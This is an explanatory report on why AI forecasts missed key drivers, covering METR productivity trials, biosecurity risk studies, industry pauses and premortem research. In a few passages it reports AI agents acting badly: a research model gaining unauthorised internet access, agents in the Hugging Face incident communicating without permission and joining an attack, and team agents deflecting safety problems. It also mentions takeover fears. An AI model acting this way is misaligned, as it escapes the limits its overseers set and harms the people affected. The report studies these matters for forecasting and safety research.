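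The November figure covers one measure at one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold. Tadepalli's objection about extra compute applies here too. Part of the swing from far behind to ahead probably comes from a change in measurement, since the group had replaced its own estimate of uplift with METR's estimate of acceleration.

A pace below 1 also doesn't show that the authors' forecasts were too early, because the scenario was faster than their median forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

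### Good at benchmarks, slow at work

The trial that changed the uplift estimates tested how AI affects real programming work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

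| Who estimated | Expected change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (predicted and actual times had correlations of about 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

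Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about the tools. The projects were large, and the programmers knew them well. The AI tools lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about how each project worked, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. The trial included only 16 programmers, too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

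Results on these projects differ from benchmark results partly because success is defined differently. AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but they usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works could pass a solution that the project's maintainers would send back.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI (METR, 2026).

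Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Even a perfectly randomised experiment can understate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 23%. If the programmer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the experiment measures a saving of only about 11%.

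The experiment's time records were also unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data, deliberately using values that favour high speedups to try to account for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimated a speedup of 20%, which is higher than the roughly 6% in METR's overall data but still well below the speedups programmers report for themselves.

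METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, such as building a polished data display that a project hardly needs.

These answers may still be too high. METR recruited whoever was willing, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

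### Which driver was missing?

Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers, so expecting a larger or smaller impact overall wouldn't have fixed both errors. A neglected variable is a better explanation if it accounts for both errors, or at least makes neither harder to explain.

**Reliability** can turn a slowdown into a large gain. Suppose a programmer tries AI on a task that takes T minutes by hand, spends c minutes prompting and checking, and does the task by hand if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is:

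time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

Suppose a programmer spends 50 minutes prompting an AI and checking its work on a two-hour task, then redoes the task by hand if the AI fails. With a 40% success rate, the task takes 122 minutes on average, slightly longer than working by hand. With an 80% success rate, it takes 74 minutes. Better reliability could therefore explain why the original programmers seemed to go from a slowdown to a speedup within a year. It might also explain some of the revenue. The AI Futures Project thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable in 2025 than it had expected. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had over $500 million in annualised revenue, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Its revenue was still a small part of the three companies' total.

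The benefit also depends on **the user's skill**. AI slowed the programmers in METR's first trial more on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less experienced workers gained most from AI. This fits two of the forecasters' errors, since they overestimated how much AI would help expert programmers and underestimated how much it would help people with basic training in biology or chemistry. The second error is less certain because it is inferred from OpenAI's risk level, which is the company's own judgement of how much its models could help.

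**Integration work** explains why gains in coding might not reach the rest of a business. Dubach points out in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that teams still have to agree on requirements, review the code and test it. If AI doubles the speed of a step that takes a quarter of a project's time, the project finishes only 12.5% sooner. Slow integration is also consistent with AI not having had a large effect on jobs. Some respondents had expected job losses to make public concern soar. But slow integration makes the revenue forecasting error harder to explain, unless companies buy AI tools long before they learn to use them well.

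Lower **prices** can raise or reduce revenue. If the quantity customers buy is proportional to price^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly demand responds to price, then:

revenue = price × quantity ∝ price^(1−ε)

When the price halves, revenue rises by 41% if the price elasticity ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% if it is 0.5. Strong demand for cheaper AI could have produced the unexpected growth, but AI Digest didn't ask for forecasts of price or usage, so we can't confirm this from its survey. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that competition between labs with similar models could force prices down and keep revenue low however capable AI becomes. Another reader warned that revenue can rise without matching demand when suppliers finance their customers' purchases. Price can't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because METR paid for the Cursor subscriptions.

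The **compute available for serving users** may better explain the error in the revenue forecast. OpenAI's shift of compute towards inference in 2025 let it sell more even without better models. The AI Futures Project's August model predicts revenue from capability, with a tenfold rise for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The group acknowledges that this leaves out the share of compute used for inference and the profit made on it. Companies could disclose how much compute they use to serve users. This variable has little to do with the trial, where the main problems were the quality of the AI's work and how well it fitted the project.

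**Willingness to pay** comes closest to explaining both misses, because people pay for the benefit they expect. The programmers in the first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and some also found working with AI less tiring. Either could keep them subscribing even if they weren't measurably faster, so revenue can grow quickly while productivity lags. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the second experiment suggests that newer tools did save time, and most AI company revenue comes from people unlike these 16 programmers.

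METR tried to measure willingness to pay for AI tools in its 2026 survey. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries and because it didn't survey employers, who receive much of the benefit. It suggests asking employers as well, and taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month so that their answers have consequences.

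## Which human responses and routes to harm do risk forecasts hold fixed?

Even a forecaster who knew how capable AI would be, and how many people would use it, couldn't tell how much harm would follow. Someone who wants to cause harm has to get hold of a capable model, get past its safeguards, have the skill to act on its advice, and beat whoever is defending the target. Companies and governments can change the odds at each step. A rough formula for this chain is:

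expected harm = N × a × s × k × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of people who would try, a is the share who can get access to the model, and s is the share of those with access who get past its safeguards. k is the chance that they are skilled enough with the AI's help, d is the chance that defenders stop them, and L is the damage if they succeed. A better model mainly raises k. If k doubles and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles. But if k doubles while new safeguards halve s and better defences raise d from 0.5 to 0.75, expected harm falls by half, even though the model has become more dangerous.

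Most forecasts cover only part of this chain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the institute's July 2025 study of biological risk, one of the few forecasts to vary safeguards as well as capabilities.

| Forecast | Links it models | What it holds fixed or excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's model of research automation | None, since it stops at capability | Any deliberate slowdown |
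| AI Futures Project's model, since August 2026 | None, since it stops at capability | Any slowdown that isn't technical |
| Murray and colleagues' method | Number of attacks, chance of success, damage | Usually the defenders' response |
| Forecasting Research Institute's biological-risk study | Skill, safeguards and screening, as stated conditions | Whether anyone adopts the safeguards |
| AI 2027 | Decisions by companies and governments | Everything outside its two endings |

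### What experts expected from AI in biology

The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Respondents then re-estimated this chance under 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026, and under some combinations of safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
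| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard is protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability adds, or about 90%. The figures are rough. In the two middle rows, the median estimate for making a virus is slightly lower than the one for passing a test about it, even though making a virus sounds more dangerous.

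Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A conditional forecast makes this kind of mistake easy to correct, because a reader can replace the 0.3% with the 1.5% that the same experts gave if AI passed the test.

But when the institute asked a second panel of 77 people later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though the question covered a slightly broader outcome that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Different people answered, so this isn't a clean test of the first study. The first panel may have been imagining more than a test score. Someone who expects a result after 2030 but has to assume it for early 2026 may picture a world in which all of AI is moving much faster. The 1.5% would then include the risk from everything else that changes in that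 world, and o3's score alone would justify a smaller increase.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

The second panel also forecast the results of an experiment on one link in the chain, the skill of an attacker with little training. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the research nonprofit Active Site, describes the trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks, including three "core" tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without the usual biosecurity filters.

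Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared this outcome with the panel's forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of success at all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
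| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The groups were small, so their order is uncertain, but every group overestimated what novices with AI could do.

The evidence that the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help is weaker. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is just inside Active Site's estimated range of 0.69 to 2.4 for an average novice. The trial did rule out the level of success they expected, since 27% would have meant about 21 successful novices instead of four. Much of their error therefore came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners, with or without AI.

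People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others. But multiplying success rates as if the tasks were independent can underestimate how many people complete them all. Multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives 2% for the AI group and 1.2% for the other group. The measured rates of completing all three were about three and six times as high, respectively, presumably because a careful or persistent person tends to succeed at several tasks. With so few successes the exact factors mean little, but a risk model that multiplies average success rates would underestimate attackers' chances in the same way.

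When 65 members of the panel learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled the estimated risk, which makes sense if most attempts would still fail at the other links.

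The trial may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some failures that seemed to result from a lack of hands-on skill had begun with the models' bad advice, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Participants may also have used the models poorly. METR (2026) notes that 40% never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose problems.

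A trial of novices also doesn't show what AI does for trained scientists, who have less to learn and may be more dangerous. METR thinks trials of experts are necessary but much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked them, though Gounder points out that no law required it to.

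For the 0.4% estimate, respondents had to assume that AI companies add good safeguards and that governments make DNA screening compulsory. The study didn't forecast whether either would happen, and Gounder still found gaps in the screening rules in 2026. Safeguards also take time to develop, and METR says recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that waits for a trial to find danger before it starts work on safeguards will have a period without them, and an estimate that assumes they are in place leaves this period out.

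### Forecasting only the fastest case

Members of the AI Futures Project had not agreed on whether their forecast dates allowed for human responses. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts accounted for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the members hadn't thought much about it, and some were assuming that the forecasts ignored slowdowns. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) resolved this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by forecasting only what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They considered this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

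There are good reasons for this decision. Predicting when something will become technically possible requires knowledge of AI, while predicting whether a government will intervene requires knowledge of politics. A single number that combines the two predictions is hard to check or correct. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. One expert might give that figure because she expects AI to remain weak, and another because she expects powerful AI and strong safeguards. The figure doesn't show that they would disagree about nearly every policy.

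The drawback is that a condition is easy to lose. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers, was November 2027. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of reaching the milestone by that date from 50% to 10%. The overall chance is then:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

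A newspaper that reported "even odds by November 2027" would overstate this reader's probability by half. The size of the gap depends on the reader's own view of politics, which the forecast leaves out.

In their next update, in November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher, good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The summary includes this condition, but the title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, leaves it out.

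Publishing several conditional forecasts side by side would help, and AI may make that easy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes an automated dashboard that collects weekly estimates from a group of AI models of the risk of various catastrophes, and of how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) rates AI forecasters as level with the best humans on ordinary questions but lists conditional questions as an open problem. Conditional questions are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the condition that didn't come true.

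### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, did describe political decisions. In its section on mid-2026, headed "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes obtaining computing power. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in August that this seemed not to have happened, though they added that they weren't experts on China. The scenario was closer on the technical gap. It put China's best models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the group's measure showed about four. So the scenario estimated the gap nearly correctly but apparently mispredicted how the government would react to it.

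The scenario's large error on public attention may partly reflect the choice of measure. The prediction used the share of Americans who name AI or technology as the country's most important problem, and that share had barely changed. People can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living first. The group thinks people are paying much more attention to AI than they were a year earlier, and wonders whether a different survey question would have been better.

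Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to slow themselves down, at least briefly. On 18 August 2026, two days after the AI Futures Project published its new condition, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Together the pauses lasted less than a month, which makes almost no difference to Kokotajlo's 10% to 90% range for the Automated Coder, January 2027 to April 2030. They matter more as evidence that a company will stop work after an incident.

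Longer slowdowns became a serious proposal that autumn. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value for now. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but point out that a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

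They also object that, unless the limits cover research too, companies will keep discovering better algorithms that they aren't yet allowed to use. Suppose effective compute normally grows by one order of magnitude a year, with 0.4 of that coming from algorithms, and companies freeze their models for a year while research continues. When the freeze ends, they can apply 0.4 orders of magnitude of improvements, which equals nearly five months of ordinary progress. The freeze therefore delays later milestones by about seven months instead of twelve. If companies have also kept buying chips, they could return almost to the original trend. A forecaster who adds the full length of a pause to every date will put the later dates too late.

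Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile, since the companies might lift the limits gradually or not at all. They also warn that developers might create a superhuman researcher through later training alone, which a perplexity limit doesn't restrict.

Governments can slow one kind of research without slowing the rest. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the US National Security Agency asked the two companies in early December 2026 to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Such measures lower a in the chain, the share of would-be attackers who can get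 the knowledge, without changing capability.

The dated forecasts predicted little of this. AI 2027 came closest, with an ending in which the leading company slows down in late 2027. But Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which development races ahead, then added the slowdown to also show a more hopeful outcome, so we can't infer from its inclusion how likely they thought it was. The slowdown also comes about a year later than OpenAI's pauses and is far more drastic. No forecast in the table above predicted a shared limit on perplexity or a government request to stop work in one field. METR's model and the later AI Futures forecasts could not have, because they exclude deliberate slowdowns.

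Missing these events has made the forecasts only slightly less accurate so far. That would change if companies adopted a long pause, and by late 2026 forecasters had more reason to give such a pause its own probability than when AI 2027 came out.

### When many agents work together

Most safety tests examine one AI agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in groups. If an agent alone causes a serious problem with probability p₁ per task, a simple forecast is that n agents will cause n × p₁ serious problems when each does one task. This assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone. If the probability per task for each agent in a group is pₙ, the forecast is wrong by a factor of pₙ/p₁, and testing more agents separately won't reveal the error.

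Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the factor can be greater than one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else, as also happens in human groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents chat as a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

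In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues found that in four simulated settings with shared resources, users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. The harm comes from how the agents' actions combine, so the overall result can be bad even when each agent serves its own user well.

METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that large numbers of agents had communicated without permission and taken part in the attack together. This makes it harder to treat interaction between agents as a problem only in simulations.

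AI 2027, an earlier scenario, did consider how AI agents act together. In it, the leading company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI researcher, and the danger grows because copies of a later model coordinate well in pursuing goals the company didn't intend. Srinivasan and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which no agent takes charge of a problem that any one of them might have caught. A forecaster who had allowed for dangerous coordination could easily have left out this failure.

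Interaction among agents is therefore a plausible neglected variable, though nobody has yet shown how much it changes the risk of serious harm. Both studies used artificial tasks, and the factor could fall below one in a well-organised team, as the result with the safety lead suggests. The factor may depend more on how a company arranges its agents than on how capable they are, in which case extrapolating capability wouldn't help predict it.

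### Warnings that undo their own forecasts

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman researcher in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause to prevent one from arriving so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also called for a pause that month, to last until alignment and security were much better, and saw a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If companies pause, neither prediction will come true, which is the result the forecasters want.

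Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a dangerous system has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody reacts, and that publishing a probability p brings about an effective pause with probability p/2. Publishing 80% then lowers the true chance to 0.8 × (1 − 0.4), or 48%. To publish a number that stays correct after people have read it, the forecaster has to solve:

p = 0.8 × (1 − p/2)

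This gives about 57%. That forecast would be well calibrated, but it would leave out the fact most useful to a government, that the chance is 80% if it does nothing. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the 80% with its condition, provided that readers don't ignore the condition.

Grading the forecast then depends on whether the condition held, and almost any year will contain some delay that a forecaster could blame for a miss. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were deliberate, but they lasted only weeks and involved one company, which few people would call substantial. Forecasters can prevent such arguments by stating beforehand how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, to void the forecast.

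Climate scientists have an easier task because they have measurements of greenhouse gases, which let Hausfather and colleagues allow for wrong guesses about emissions in old projections. There is no comparable record of how far AI developers have held back, though the audited logs of companies' chip use that Larsen and Dean propose would provide part of one.

Acting on warnings also distorts forecasters' overall record. If companies act on the most convincing forecasts, those forecasts can no longer be tested. Graders are left mainly with the ones nobody acted on, which could make forecasters look worse than they are. Forecasters could also look better than they are if someone credits a warning with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen.

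For rare disasters, outcomes would give little guidance even if nobody responded. A year without a major human-caused epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Such a year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.012, and it would take about 190 of them in a row to favour it by a factor of ten. Graders can learn far more from the date at which AI matched the virologists and from the result of the laboratory trial, because both were known within about a year of the forecasts.

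## Why do forecasters overlook drivers, and does a premortem help?

Few of the drivers missing from AI forecasts were secret. In 2020 anyone could have worked out that companies might train their models for longer, or that governments might react to a dangerous technology. Forecasters knew such things but left them out of their models or gave them little weight. Psychologists reproduced this kind of oversight decades ago with a much simpler problem, a car that won't start.

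### Out of sight, out of mind

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree, for a car that won't start, had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

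A student who noticed the missing branches would have moved their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for the students and for professional mechanics who did the same task.

| Who saw which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
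| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column shows the total share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and "all other problems". Students with a shortened tree gave "all other problems" far less than this total because they spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see. The first of these groups gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% from people with the full tree.

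The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16%. The comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics in total, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

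In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This matters more for risk forecasts than the first result. If an analyst leaves a route to harm off the diagram, readers may underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge where it comes from.

One cause is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as about the worst that could happen. In 2020, AI forecasters had seen language models improve mainly through larger training runs, so those examples came to mind most easily.

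Slovic and colleagues also list the ways in which experts miss paths to disaster, and several match failures in AI forecasts. One is a frozen driver. Engineers who build dams and levees may treat the number of people on the flood plain as fixed, but protection encourages people to build there, and damage per flood can rise so much that the average yearly loss ends up higher than before. Another is a missing relation between inputs. Engineers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had designed several safety systems to be independent but had run their cables close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

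### Why spelling out a possibility makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The support for a description, s, is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. A vague description usually brings less to mind than a list of its parts. Suppose a forecaster gives a support of 3 to "something unexpected speeds up AI" and 7 to "nothing does", for a probability of 3/(3+7), or 30%. A colleague then replaces the vague phrase with three examples: longer training runs, models that think before answering, and AI that does AI research. If their supports are 2, 2 and 1, the total is 5 and the probability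 rises to 5/(5+7), or 42%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Support theory explains why the two answers differ but doesn't establish which is closer to the truth, so the 42% is not necessarily better. The car experiment has the same limit, since its last column compares one group's judgements with another's and not with records of real breakdowns. Spelling out an event raises its judged probability and spelling out the alternative lowers it, so a fair exercise has to do both. A forecaster who lists ten things that could speed AI up and nothing that could slow it down will probably end up with dates that are too early.

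Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many of 100 such cases?" may help a little, although the car question was already in that form.

### Assumptions that outlive their evidence

Forecasters can also miss a driver because they inherit an assumption and never revisit it. In *Forecasting*, William Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on the choice of method, and that forecasters often kept relying on assumptions after newer evidence had made them outdated. He called this assumption drag, and it tends to produce frozen drivers.

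American energy forecasts are a clear example. Before the 1973 oil embargo, energy use had grown along with the economy, and many forecasters assumed this would continue. Instead, the economy began to use energy more efficiently. As Craig, Gadgil and Koomey recount in *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range that dozens of forecasts had given in the 1970s.

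More elaborate models wouldn't have solved the problem. Craig and colleagues found no evidence that complex models predict better than simple ones. They describe a multimillion-dollar energy study at an international research institute. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced its results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of the study's key assumptions, so the model had added little to what its builders already believed.

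Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, measured how wrong assumptions affect forecasts of German GDP. More than 75% of the variation in squared forecast errors was associated with squared errors in the assumptions. Yet removing every assumption error would have cut the typical forecast error by only about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. The study covers only assumptions that the forecasters wrote down, so it can't show how much error came from unwritten ones.

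In a later essay, *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, Ascher recommends starting with a broad map of possible influences and then selecting which ones to model, because poorly understood factors can make a model less accurate. He notes that long-term environmental models often left out technological progress, and that the early models for the Club of Rome, a think tank, assumed nobody would respond to rising pollution. A premortem is one way to draw the broad map.

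### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. *The premortem*, a review of the method and its evidence, describes his steps, which need only small changes to suit a forecast.

1. **Assume failure.** The leader explains the forecast to the group and then announces that it has failed badly. The leader also has to say in which direction, since a date can turn out too early or too late.
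2. **Write reasons alone.** Each person lists every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or office politics.
3. **Pool them.** Each person reads out one reason in turn, beginning with the person in charge, until the group has recorded them all.
4. **Rank them.** Klein has the project manager review the list. Forecasters can go further and estimate how likely each reason is and how far it would move the answer.
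5. **Revise.** The group changes the model, widens the range or states a condition.

The first step uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining an imagined future event as if it had already happened. Telling people that a plan failed requires them to explain why, whereas they may simply answer no if asked whether it could fail.

The announcement also makes criticism acceptable. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem brought out facts that people in the room already knew, but the example doesn't show that it can find a driver nobody there has considered, which is harder.

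### What the trials measured

A premortem might produce more reasons, lower people's confidence, produce reasons that prove right, or improve the forecast. The evidence for each of these effects is very different, though advocates often treat them as one benefit.

In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess how good the reasons were. Klein cited this one experiment when he wrote that prospective hindsight had improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, but according to *The premortem*, the experiment didn't find that.

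Suppose a group lists ten reasons why a forecast might fail, and two prove right. If a premortem increases the list to 13 but the same two prove right, it has only given the group three more false alarms to investigate.

**Lower confidence** is the best-supported effect of a premortem. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. But confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions. A forecaster could similarly worry about a missing driver, make a small adjustment and then feel safe again.

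In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Imagining that the plan had succeeded made no clear difference compared with doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence fell about equally whether people worked alone or in groups. This is mildly encouraging for analysts who forecast alone, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit from working in groups.

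Lower confidence improves forecasts only for people who were overconfident. Many people are. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they consider 98% certain to contain the true value, 20% to 50% of the true values fall outside. The table shows how lower confidence affects accuracy, measured by the expected Brier score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

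| How often such events really happen | Forecaster says 90% | Forecaster says 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the time | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Moving from 90% to 70% helps the overconfident forecaster in the top row and hurts the accurate one in the bottom row, but neither has found a missing driver.

In 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to testing whether the reasons people give in a premortem prove right. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and taught each team either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The premortem teams found more risks that a panel of senior academics rated both creative and plausible. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the serious, hard-to-predict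 problems that the project had missed.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone looking for neglected variables, because the judges could compare the teams' reasons with what had happened. But all the teams, probably 17 to 25 of them, worked on the same case. Experienced engineers can also foresee how a torpedo project might go wrong more easily than anyone can foresee how AI might develop over thirty years.

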